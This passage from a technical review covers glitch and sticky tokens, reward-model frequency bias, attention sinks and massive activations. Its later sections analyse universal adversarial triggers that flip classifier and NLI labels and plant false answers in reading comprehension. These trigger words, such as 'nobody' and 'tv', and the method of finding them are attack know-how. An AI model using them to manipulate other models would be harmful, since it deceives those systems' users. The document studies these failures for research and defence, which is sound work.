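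Another limitation of the test is that it measures whether a model can produce a token, not what the token does in the input. Jamba, a model from AI21, gives its start-of-text symbol a probability of about one in a hundred million even in these prompts, because the symbol appeared constantly in its training input but the model never had to predict it. Control symbols, which are very common among sticky tokens, can therefore look untrained on this test even when they are very well trained as inputs.

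### Newer methods of detection and repair

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* reports 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models, which together use three tokenizers and 182,517 vocabulary entries. These tokens tend to form clusters in the embedding space, as expected if unseen tokens have similar vectors. A detector that searches for the clusters had a precision of up to 99.44%, but it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens on average, so many evidently lie outside them.

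*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* proposes a score that needs only the output table. It uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table $W$ as a sum of perpendicular directions, ordered by strength:

$$W = U S V^{\top}, \qquad \text{WPS}(v) = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{vk}|$$

Here $S_k$ is the strength of direction $k$ and $U_{vk}$ is token $v$'s share in it. Their product $S_k U_{vk}$ is the token's coordinate along direction $k$, so the score adds up the sizes of the token's coordinates, which is another way to measure the length of its output vector. Tokens with unusually low scores make up 4.88% of the vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.87% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.17% in Gemma-2-2B.

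In GPT-OSS-120B they include reserved entries, phrases from Chinese gambling advertisements and one token that users had already reported as faulty. In Gemma-2-2B they are mainly single characters and control characters. The paper leaves a comparison with known glitch tokens to future work. Standard Adam can leave rare tokens with longer vectors than frequent ones, in which case searching for short vectors would miss the rare tokens.

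More is known about repair, thanks to a comparison by Tang and colleagues. They tested four methods on ten models, using their broad definition of a glitch token:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity inside the network while it runs | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | The embeddings of the faulty tokens | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained branch to the network | 70.73% |
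| GlitchPatch | How the text is split into tokens | 85.10% |

GlitchPatch is Tang and colleagues' own method, so independent tests might find a smaller gap. But if GlitchEdit's new embeddings repair more than half of the tokens, the rest of the network must already be able to handle those strings.

Splitting the token differently does not always help. When Tang and colleagues replaced each faulty token with the two pieces from which the tokenizer had built it, they repaired only 38% to 44% of the tokens in three models. Splitting each token into characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54%. GlitchPatch does better because it searches many splits for one that the model handles well. If a missing or bad vector were the only problem, almost any split into normal tokens should work, so some of these failures probably reflect a general difficulty with unusual strings, or with spelling and counting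 letters.

Tang and colleagues also tried deleting the tokenizer rules that create the faulty tokens. This repaired 37% of the faulty tokens in Llama 3.1 8B but damaged almost 10% of the normal ones. Some faulty tokens are fragments that the tokenizer needs to build common words. In the newer Qwen model, for example, removing "rastructure" also prevents the tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure".

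### Reward models and common words

The evidence for frequent tokens comes mainly from Christian and colleagues. They studied ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built from versions of Gemma 2 or Llama 3. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then repeated the question with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest". Every token in a model's vocabulary was a possible answer, which meant about 256,000 answers for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

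They took word frequencies from a reference work on written and spoken English and fitted a straight line predicting a word's score from the logarithm of its frequency. A positive slope means that more common words score higher. Because positive words are more common in English than negative ones, they repeated the analysis while controlling for how positive or negative each word is. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, with a statistically significant positive slope.

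| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the "mere-exposure effect", people's tendency to like things they have encountered often. They suspect that the reward model inherits the preference from the language model it is built on. That would be a fault, because a reward model should judge how good an answer is, not how common its words are.

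The result is weaker than this comparison suggests. Controlling for sentiment mostly removes the effect of frequency for "best" but leaves it in half the models for "greatest", even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing and produce very similar scores. Many words have no sentiment rating, so the control may also have reduced the sample, making a real effect harder to detect. The main text plots the slopes without giving their values, so readers can't tell from the number of significant results how much frequency matters.

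The effect holds up better for the "worst" question, and sentiment cannot easily explain it. But common words may be better answers. Someone who asks for the worst thing ever in one word probably expects "war" or "death" rather than an obscure synonym, and the people whose choices trained the reward models may have had the same preference. The frequencies also describe English in general, not the text Gemma and Llama were trained on, and they do not cover code fragments, foreign words or under-trained tokens.

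Other results suggest that reward models do inherit something from their base models. Christian and colleagues tried to predict how similar two models' rankings would be. The best explanation combined the models' positions on a public leaderboard with whether they shared a base model, which together accounted for 80% of the variation. However, leaderboard position had a much larger coefficient (0.69) than sharing a base model (0.05).

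Frequency also doesn't explain some of the highest scores. In the smallest Gemma-based model, the top answers to the "greatest" question include "felicity" and "sonder", a rare word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. "Sonder" also scores highly as the *worst* thing ever, as do "depends" and "impossible". Scoring highly on opposite questions is the closest thing in this study to a universal effect. "Depends" is a reasonable reply to both questions, but "sonder" is not.

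### Dominant directions in the output table

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* claims more broadly that vocabulary over-represented in the training text creates dominant directions in the output table. When the hidden state points along one of the directions from the decomposition, the scores of the tokens that contribute most to that direction rise the most. The paper lists the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions in three models.

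In GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction favors commas, brackets and words such as "and", "the" and "to", which fits the claim. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction favors English words spelled as they were before the nineteenth century, when printers often used "ſ" for *s*, as in "itſelf". The top tokens for another direction of this kind have an average cosine similarity of 0.88. The paper concludes that Gemma's training text contains a lot of old printed English. Gemma's structure barely changed when the developers turned the base model into an assistant, so that structure must date from pretraining.

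The paper infers this only from the table, without counting any training text, and Land and Bartolo's findings suggest nearly the opposite explanation. They found many tokens containing "ſ" among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of the same size. Since under-trained tokens tend to have similar output vectors, a tight cluster of archaic spellings could mean that the tokenizer was trained on old books that were mostly missing from the model's training text.

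This reading is consistent with the decomposition. Each direction contributes a term $S_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ to the table, where $u_k$ holds the tokens' shares and $v_k$ is the direction itself. Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ gives the same table, so it is arbitrary which end counts as the top. If a direction runs from very common tokens to tokens that never occur, the top 20 may be the most common tokens in one model and tokens that never occur in another.

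The strength of the first direction can also be misleading. The paper takes it as a sign of how the model selects words, and the direction is 3.8 times as strong as the second in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times as strong in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But if all output vectors share a large mean, the strongest direction will lie close to that mean. A component identical in every output vector adds the same amount to every token's score, which does not change the softmax output, so only differences between tokens along that direction can affect the output. Applying the decomposition to OLMo, for which token counts exist, would show whether the clusters contain frequent or neglected tokens.

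### Two ends of one scale

Rarity and frequency can both leave a mark on the same table. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of an average part $\bar{h}$, which is the same for every text, and a part $h'$ that depends on the text. The score of token $i$ is then

$$e_i \cdot h = e_i \cdot \bar{h} + e_i \cdot h'$$

The first term is a fixed advantage or handicap. If a model knew nothing about the context, it would do best by giving each token a probability equal to its frequency $f_i$, which requires

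$$e_i \cdot \bar{h} = \log f_i + c$$

with the same constant $c$ for all tokens. Frequent tokens get an advantage and rare tokens a handicap, which has no limit for a token that never occurs.

McCormick (2025) describes a built-in bias in GPT-2 towards "the" and "and" and against very rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". When he looks for the tokens that best match a vector inside the model, he often gets tokens from one of these two extremes, so he filters them out to see others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* likewise finds that language models constantly give frequent tokens a high probability, although the context influences which ones, and treats this as a sensible guessing strategy.

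Frequent tokens clearly have more influence as predictions. Under-trained tokens can be more disruptive as inputs, because the layers have never learned to process them. Most transformers also rescale the vectors inside each layer, which can turn small random differences in even a very short vector into a full-sized but meaningless signal. A well-trained token's vector instead reflects what the model learned from many examples, including any unwanted preference.

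The reward models only partly fit this explanation. A reward model usually has no output table, because developers replace it with a single vector that turns the final hidden state into a score. A preference for common words would therefore have to reach the score through the input embeddings and the layers. Christian and colleagues propose that this happens but do not trace how.

### Can rarity explain a universal effect?

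The research on under-trained tokens concerns erratic output, and the study by Christian and colleagues concerns reward scores. Neither deals with the other two kinds of effect described at the beginning, changed labels and similarity scores. The claim about the output table concerns which words a model tends to produce, not the effect of adding a token.

Erratic output is also poor evidence that a token is universal, because a universal token should make one outcome win clearly, whatever the wording. Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve slightly different wordings of a request to repeat a string, and only two tokens produced essentially the same answer for all twelve. For some tokens, the answer changed even when they reran an identical request at a setting that should remove all randomness. They guess that several answers had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

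Glitch tokens also seem to have a limited effect on the text around them. Tang and colleagues had a language model write passages containing such tokens and measured how well each tested model predicted the 32 tokens that followed. Replacing the glitch token with a better split lowered the loss on these tokens by an average of 3.8%. It changed the accuracy of answers about neighboring normal words by at most 0.2 percentage points. These tests used language models, so the effect on a text embedding could be larger.

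Sticky tokens and under-trained tokens also differ in number. Land and Bartolo confirmed 2,450 under-trained tokens in Qwen1.5 32B, while the embedding model gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, with a vocabulary of almost the same size, has 103 sticky tokens. The two models belong to different generations, but if they have similar numbers of under-trained tokens, more than 95% of those tokens are not sticky, even in the unlikely case that every sticky token is under-trained.

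Rarity could still make a token more likely to be sticky. "Jahrhund", a sticky token in SFR-Embedding-Mistral, looks like a leftover from building "Jahrhundert", the German word for "century". No published study seems to have compared a full list of sticky tokens with a list of under-trained ones for the same model. Even a small overlap would be informative, because in a model with 18 sticky tokens and 1% of its vocabulary under-trained, chance would produce an average overlap of only 0.18 tokens.

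"Lucrarea", a Romanian word, is a plausible candidate for such an overlap. T5's developers included Romanian in the text for the tokenizer but trained the model mainly on English, and this kind of mismatch produces under-trained tokens. But the ordinary English words "grains" and "photographed" are also sticky in the same Sentence-T5 model, and both must have appeared many times in T5's training data.

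## How can one token outweigh the rest of a text inside the network?

Neither rarity nor share of the token vectors explains why "grains" is sticky in Sentence-T5-base. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes a plain average of token vectors as a common choice. In such an average, eight tokens added to a 20-token sentence supply 29% of the vectors, whichever token they are. The difference between "lucrarea" and "and" must therefore come from the length of the added vectors, their direction, or their effect on the other 20 vectors.

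If each added vector were three times as long as the others, the share would rise from 29% to 55%. T5 leaves limited room for this, because its encoder ends with a normalisation step that gives all vectors the same length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. A learned scale factor for each entry then stretches some directions more than others, so the final lengths can still differ somewhat.

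Any repeated token has an advantage in direction, because its copies have similar vectors that add up almost fully, while the vectors of different words partly cancel. If all vectors have length 1 and the sentence's own 20 vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, those 20 add up to a length of about 14.5, while eight identical copies add up to 8. But "and" gets this advantage too, and it probably also lies near the shared direction. The most promising difference is therefore the token's effect on the other tokens through attention.

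### How attention spreads a token's influence

Suppose that, at every position, the sentence's own 20 tokens have an attention score of 0 and each copy of the added token has a score of $s$. Softmax then gives the eight copies a total weight of

$$w = \frac{8e^{s}}{20 + 8e^{s}}$$

| Score of the added token | Total weight on eight copies | Number of copies with score 0 that would draw the same weight |
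|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 8 |
| 1 | 52% | 22 |
| 2 | 75% | 59 |
| 3 | 89% | 161 |

For a token to outweigh the rest of every text, its key must match the queries of nearly all other tokens. This can happen when queries share an average direction, as Godey and colleagues observed in MultiBERT, because a key pointing in that direction scores highly everywhere.

The model then uses the same weights to combine the value vectors. If $v_t$ is the added token's value and $\bar{v}_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values at position $i$, the output at that position is

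$$o_i = w\,v_t + (1-w)\,\bar{v}_i$$

The network applies a linear map to this output and adds the result to the vector at position $i$. The first term is the same at every position, so averaging over the text leaves it unchanged. The second term, which contains the information passed between the sentence's own words, shrinks, falling to a quarter of its original size with a score of 2.

The token can therefore change the other 20 vectors as well as supply eight of its own. The change depends on $v_t$. If $v_t is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing and only reduces how much the other words affect one another. If $v_t$ is large, the token adds the same vector to every position. *Attention Sinks* (2025) works through an example with a large $v_t$, in which a separator symbol receives nearly all the attention of the tokens after it and its value vector marks each of them in the same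 way.

Some embedding models, including the bge models, use only the final vector of a control symbol at the start of the text instead of averaging all the token vectors. When a token is added elsewhere, its own vector is not part of the embedding. Chen and colleagues still found 20 sticky tokens in bge-base-en-v1.5. These tokens must act through attention, but this doesn't show that they receive an unusual amount of attention weight.

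### Attention weights in Sentence-T5-base

Chen and colleagues measured those weights in one model, Sentence-T5-base. They added either sticky tokens or randomly chosen normal ones to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and recorded how much weight each attention head gave the added token from every position in the text.

In the middle layers, sticky tokens received attention weights above 0.4 more often than normal tokens did. If attention were equal, one token added to a 20-token sentence would get a weight of about 0.05. To get 0.4, its score before softmax would have to be about 2.6 higher than the other tokens' scores. The weights above 0.4 are probably for single copies of a token, because eight copies with equal weights could not have more than 0.125 each.

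Chen and colleagues also compared the two sets of weights layer by layer, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's values would have to move to match the other's. The distance was moderate in layers 1 to 6, then increased up to layer 12, the last. They interpret this as small irregularities growing from layer to layer. But a constant preference for sticky tokens would also produce a growing distance if attention becomes sharper in later layers.

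This evidence is a correlation in a single model. The sticky tokens tested included the end marker, which appears at the end of ordinary T5 inputs and which T5 may weight heavily anyway. The published comparison does not separate control symbols from words like "grains". Chen and colleagues also did not intervene, for example by lowering a sticky token's attention scores to see whether the similarities return to normal.

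Such an intervention is feasible. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that process sound and images as well as text, setting a single entry of certain tokens' key vectors to zero removed most of the attention those tokens received.

### Attention sinks

The tokens in that experiment were attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Researchers have studied sinks much more thoroughly than sticky tokens, mostly in models that generate text. In those models, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the usual sinks are the first token, punctuation and words with little meaning. In older encoders, they are the start and separator symbols.

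Embedding models have sinks too. *JTCSE* (2025) found that the deep layers of BERT-like sentence encoders usually give too much attention to the separator symbol or the punctuation at the end of the sentence.

No single cutoff defines a sink. One criterion in the survey requires a token's total attention to be far above the average, for instance 1,000 times as high. In a text of $T$ tokens, the weights from all positions add up to $T$, so the average total is 1 and the maximum is $T$. No token in a short sentence can therefore meet this criterion, and the weights in Sentence-T5-base can't show whether sticky tokens are sinks in this strict sense.

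Softmax encourages sinks because the attention weights must add up to one. A head that detects a particular relation, such as a verb and its object, often finds nothing relevant, but it still has to assign its full weight somewhere. If it puts 95% on a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is also close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes sinks as storing extra attention without contributing to the values. Sinks did not emerge when the researchers relaxed the dependence between tokens' attention scores. *Softpick* (2025) also links sinks to the rule that weights add up to one.

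Two other explanations may also be correct. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep a model from mixing information from different tokens too thoroughly. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training itself pushes softmax to concentrate its weight, so a sink could be a by-product.

### Massive activations

In many language models, the vectors at sink tokens also contain a few very large numbers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest entry in Llama 2 7B's vectors was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in the same two entries of the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

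When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of these numbers to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The model evidently relies on the numbers as constants, because their small variations from text to text make no difference.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how such a constant leads to an attention sink in Llama and Qwen models:

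1. In an early layer, the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) produces outputs of roughly $\lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$ in a few entries $k$. Here $h$ is the token's normalised vector, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a direction that these entries share. Only a token whose vector lies close to $s$ gets a massive activation.
2. Each later layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the huge numbers persist.
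3. Before each attention step, normalisation divides the vector by its length. The huge numbers account for nearly all of that length, so the other entries shrink almost to zero, and different tokens end up with nearly identical vectors.
4. Their keys are therefore nearly identical in every text. In some heads this fixed key lies closer to the usual queries than ordinary keys do, and it draws most of the weight.

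Massive activations are a detailed example of how a network can treat a token the same way in every context. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a single entry in the input to the feed-forward block determines whether a token develops massive activations, and that the entry's position is fixed for each model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues then trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model, changing part of the design or training each time. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of attention heads in which the first token is a sink. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

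| Version | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function applied to each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| A gate that can turn down each attention head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

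Sinks can exist without massive activations. The gate almost eliminates sinks without making predictions worse, which supports the idea that a model uses a sink to silence a head when it has no other way to do so. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims that some tasks require sinks, but that need not conflict with this result, since the gate gives the model another way to silence a head.

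Massive activations probably do not explain sticky tokens by adding very long vectors to the average. In the models Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, late layers cancel these activations before the final output. The timing also differs, since massive activations in Llama 2 7B appear in layer 2 of 32 and then stay almost constant, whereas the attention gap in Sentence-T5-base grows throughout the second half of the network.

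### Why start, end and separator tokens take the role

In models that generate text, whether a token develops massive activations depends more on its position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text and found that over 98% developed massive activations there, although few did at other positions. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. For that token, attention is then a fixed linear map, which turns the token's vector towards the direction $s$.

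The few exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values. In this setting, a lack of training makes a token less likely to become a sink.

Full stops and line breaks have the same effect at other positions. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned scale factors of the early normalisation steps, so they come out of those steps with unusually large values. As a result, they attend mostly to themselves, as the first token does. This effect comes from a property of the token's own embedding, which is the kind of cause we need to explain universal tokens.

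Training can also tie the role of attention sink to a particular symbol. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* compared models trained with and without a fixed start marker. In one model trained with the marker always present, removing it at test time cut the paper's measure of sink strength from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A comparable model trained without a fixed marker still scored about 65%, using whatever token came first as the sink.

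*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) placed a fixed mask symbol at various positions during pretraining. When the symbol was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token became the attention sink again. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that in OLMo, which has no start marker, the first token and the first punctuation mark shared the attention even when the words were in random order.

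Encoders such as T5 and BERT let every token attend to every other, so the first token has no special restriction. But start, end and separator symbols occur in nearly every training text and have little meaning of their own. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store constants in such tokens because overwriting a meaningful word would lose information.

### Repeated tokens

Sticky tokens are usually tested in groups of eight copies, and repetition can itself turn a token into a sink. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated why language models sometimes produce unrelated text after repeating a word many times. They found that the first attention layer marks the first token of a text, and one or two neurons in an early layer then greatly increase the length of its vector. A long run of one word activates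 the same neurons.

The cause is that attention computes an average. Suppose $n$ copies of a token follow a fixed beginning of $k$ tokens. If each copy has the score $s$ and the value $v_t$, the output at the last position is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j} v_j + n\,e^{s}\,v_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j} + n\,e^{s}}$$

As $n$ grows, the beginning matters less and the layer's output approaches $v_t$, its output for the token alone. The model therefore treats the repeated token like the first token of a text.

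Yona and colleagues confirmed the role of the neurons by disabling them, which shortened the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated tokens. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the effect took about 450 repetitions in the first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in a Llama 3 model. Some words, such as "dust", did not become sinks in Llama 2 even after many repetitions. This mechanism is unlikely to explain "lucrarea", because there were only eight copies and the first token in an encoder like Sentence-T5 can also attend to the tokens after it.

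But the averaging formula still applies to encoders. It depends on $n e^{s}$, so a higher score has the same effect as more copies. If "lucrarea" scored 3 points higher than "and", eight copies of it would have as much weight as 161 copies of "and". Enough copies of either word might then pull a text embedding towards that word's own, but "and" would need far more. Chen and colleagues' published curves do not extend far enough to test this.

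### Control symbols and ordinary words

Attention sinks may explain why some control symbols are sticky tokens. The symbols that tend to become sinks in encoders are the separator and the end marker. Chen and colleagues list the separator among their examples of sticky tokens for 8 of the 17 checkpoints that share BERT's 30,522-entry vocabulary, and the end marker is sticky in every T5-based checkpoint.

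A token can attract a lot of attention without distorting the result, especially if its value vector is small. *CTR-Sink* (2025) inserted extra copies of BERT's start symbol at several points in descriptions of users' past behavior. Each copy drew more attention than the other tokens, but the insertions improved the model's predictions of what users would click on. Full stops are also common sinks, and ordinary sentences that contain them still get usable embeddings.

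But few sticky tokens are control symbols, and sinks explain the ordinary words much less well. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of", in a group of models that includes Mistral 7B. Yet the sticky tokens of GritLM-7B, which is derived from Mistral 7B, include "adventures" and "village", whose clear meanings should make them poor places to store constants.

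"Lucrarea" might be an intermediate case. Its text embedding reportedly resembles the end marker's, and its key may too in some layers. Comparing the two keys would be simple, but no published study appears to have done so.

### A classifier without a clear attention effect

Work on sentiment classification suggests that a universal trigger does not need to dominate attention. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) built triggers for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Adding five tokens cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 10% on negative reviews. The researchers expected these tokens to receive disproportionate attention but found no conclusive evidence that they did.

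They present this as a preliminary check, so a weaker or less consistent attention effect could still exist. Some researchers who study chat models have linked attention dominance to universality, and the role of attention may differ between tasks.

Adversarial tokens might not need unusually high attention to change a classifier's label. Each token contributes $w\,v_t$ to the attention output, where $w$ is its attention weight and $v_t$ is its value vector. Even if attention were equal across tokens, five tokens added to a 20-token review would get 20% of the weight. That could be enough to change the label if their value vectors point strongly towards the wrong answer.

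## When is the token a word that the training data ties to an answer?

If a word occurs almost only in training texts with one label, a classifier can lower its training loss by choosing that label whenever the word appears. This rule works on the training data, and usually on test data collected the same way, but adding the word to an unrelated text may produce the same label. On this account, a universal adversarial token is a word with a strong label association, which is a statistical link between a word and an answer in the training data.

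### Trigger words in natural language inference

The best evidence comes from the single words that Wallace and colleagues added to sentence pairs from SNLI, a large dataset in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One of their models gave these answers without an added word and with one in front of the second sentence:

| Correct answer | Added word | "Follows" | "Neither" | "Contradicts" |
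|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | none | 89.46% | 8.58% | 1.96% |
| Follows | nobody | 0.15% | 0.42% | 99.43% |
| Follows | never | 1.07% | 3.03% | 95.90% |
| Follows | sad | 0.50% | 94.19% | 5.31% |
| Follows | championship | 0.06% | 98.40% | 1.54% |
| Contradicts | none | 5.10% | 10.10% | 84.80% |
| Contradicts | joyously | 0.03% | 29.04% | 70.93% |

Some of these words have meanings that fit the answer they trigger. "Nobody" and "never" deny things, and "championship" introduces something the first sentence probably doesn't mention. Other triggers for "contradicts", such as "sleeping", "cats" and "zombies", don't deny anything. They probably work because people who have to invent a false statement about an ordinary scene often turn to the same few ideas.

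The models' answers on contradictory pairs were much harder to change. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap for every pair. This may explain why almost no trigger produced "follows". It does not explain why "joyously", which is strongly associated with "neither", changed the answer to "neither" for so few contradictory pairs. Other evidence in the text can evidently outweigh even a strong association.

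### Pointwise mutual information

To compare the triggers with the training data, Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(\textit{word}, \textit{label}) = \log \frac{p(\textit{word}, \textit{label})}{p(\textit{word})\,p(\textit{label})}$$

Suppose a dataset has 300,000 pairs, 100,000 for each answer. "Nobody" occurs in 3,000 of the second sentences, of which 2,900 are contradictions and 50 belong to each of the other answers. Its PMI with "contradicts" is

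$$\log \frac{2{,}900/300{,}000}{(3{,}000/300{,}000)\times(1/3)} = \log 2.9 \approx 1.06$$

A word spread evenly over the three answers has a PMI of 0. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.10. This is higher than the PMI of "nobody", although a single occurrence is no evidence of a pattern. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. In this example, "nobody" would then score about 1.00 and the word that occurs once about 0.01.

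They ranked all the words in SNLI's second sentences this way and checked where ten triggers for each answer fell. All ten triggers for "contradicts" were in the top 3%, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten for "neither" were in the top 2%. For "follows", the answer that triggers rarely produced, only five of the ten were in the top 5%, and "conspicuous" and "environments" were in the bottom third. The triggers with the strongest associations therefore also had the strongest effects.

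In a second test, Wallace and colleagues chose words using counts instead of the model. They took the words with the highest PMI for "contradicts" and added them to pairs whose correct answer was "follows". Accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The results cover only three words and one model, but they are strong evidence for label association because simple counts predicted which words would work. The result for "tv" is especially strong evidence because the word's meaning gives no reason to answer "contradicts".

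PMI also suggests why such a word could affect every text in the same way. Suppose a classifier treats words as independent of one another once the label is known. Its score for label $y$ is then

$$\log p(y \mid w_1, \dots, w_n) = \log p(y) + \sum_i \text{PMI}(w_i, y) + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all labels. An added word contributes a fixed amount to each label's score, whatever the other words are. With the invented counts above, "nobody" makes "contradicts" 58 times as likely relative to each of the other answers. A pair with probabilities of 90% for "follows" and 5% for each alternative would move to about 75% for "contradicts".

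Neural networks can also learn how words interact, so the formula describes them only roughly. But the more a network relies on individual words, the more universal the effect of a word strongly associated with an answer should be.

### How single words become predictive

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains how these associations arise. It argues that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should reveal the answer. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative film review, for instance after "not". But the habits of the people who write or select the examples make some words predictive of the answer.

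Their model of this process is simple. Someone draws a text containing "amazing" from an unbiased source, where half of such texts are positive. If the text is negative, the person rejects it with probability $r$ and draws another. The positive half all survives, but only a share $1-r$ of the negative half does, so the probability that a text containing the word is positive becomes

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

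This is 0.50 when $r$ is 0, 0.67 when $r$ is 0.5, and 0.91 when $r$ is 0.9. Gardner and colleagues put "nobody" in SNLI close to the extreme case of $r = 1$. They claim only that the result is similar to rejecting examples, not that people write datasets that way.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share stays at $1/(2-r)$ and only becomes easier to detect. Employing more writers helps if their habits differ, but shared instructions can give them all the same habit.

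To find such words, Gardner and colleagues used a statistic that also takes into account how often a word occurs:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of the word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences have the same label, $z$ is 1.4 for a word that occurs 100 times and 14 for one that occurs 10,000 times, although the two words have the same PMI. The test found many more associated words in SNLI than a ranking by PMI would suggest, including very common ones such as "for" and "to".

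They then checked whether these weaker associations affect transformers. They gave ALBERT, a transformer trained on SNLI, a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each answer, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The predicted probability of the associated answer was higher for the first group by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". In RoBERTa, trained on a similar dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference for "follows" was only 2.2 points.

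These shifts are much smaller than the effect of "nobody", and Gardner and colleagues note that such words need not be universal triggers. They also caution that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences. Words therefore seem to differ in how strongly they are tied to a label, with universal tokens tied most strongly.

Developers can avoid many of these associations. *Jamp* (2023), which introduces a Japanese dataset for reasoning about time, tests the words for them while generating the examples and changes the vocabulary and templates where necessary. Most words in the finished dataset have no detectable association with an answer, whereas many words in the earlier Temporal NLI dataset do. If the label-association account is right, single words should influence a model trained on *Jamp* much less, but no published study appears to have tested this.

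### A partial fit in reading comprehension

The account works less well for a task where a model answers a question by selecting part of a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues added a fixed false answer, surrounded by other words, to each paragraph and counted how often the model chose that answer. They measured association as the PMI between each question type and the words within four positions of the correct answers.

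"Because" had the highest PMI of any word before answers to "why" questions, and it appears in the trigger for those questions. But "how" is part of a trigger for "who" questions and never occurs within four words before their answers. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers directly from words with high PMI, made twenty random selections for each question type and reported the best one. The table shows how often the model chose the false answer:

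| Question | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With words found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

High-PMI words achieved more than half of the search's improvement for "who" questions, but little or none for other question types. Word order also mattered, which an association between single words and an answer cannot explain. Shuffling the words around the false answer lowered the average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7% for "why" questions, but only from 42.9% to 34.8% for "where" questions.

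Part of the explanation may be that the model learned a more general rule from its data, matching each type of question with a type of answer, so that any place name can answer "where". When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "when?", the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why". Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in a trigger also left it about as effective.

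### Transfer through shared embeddings

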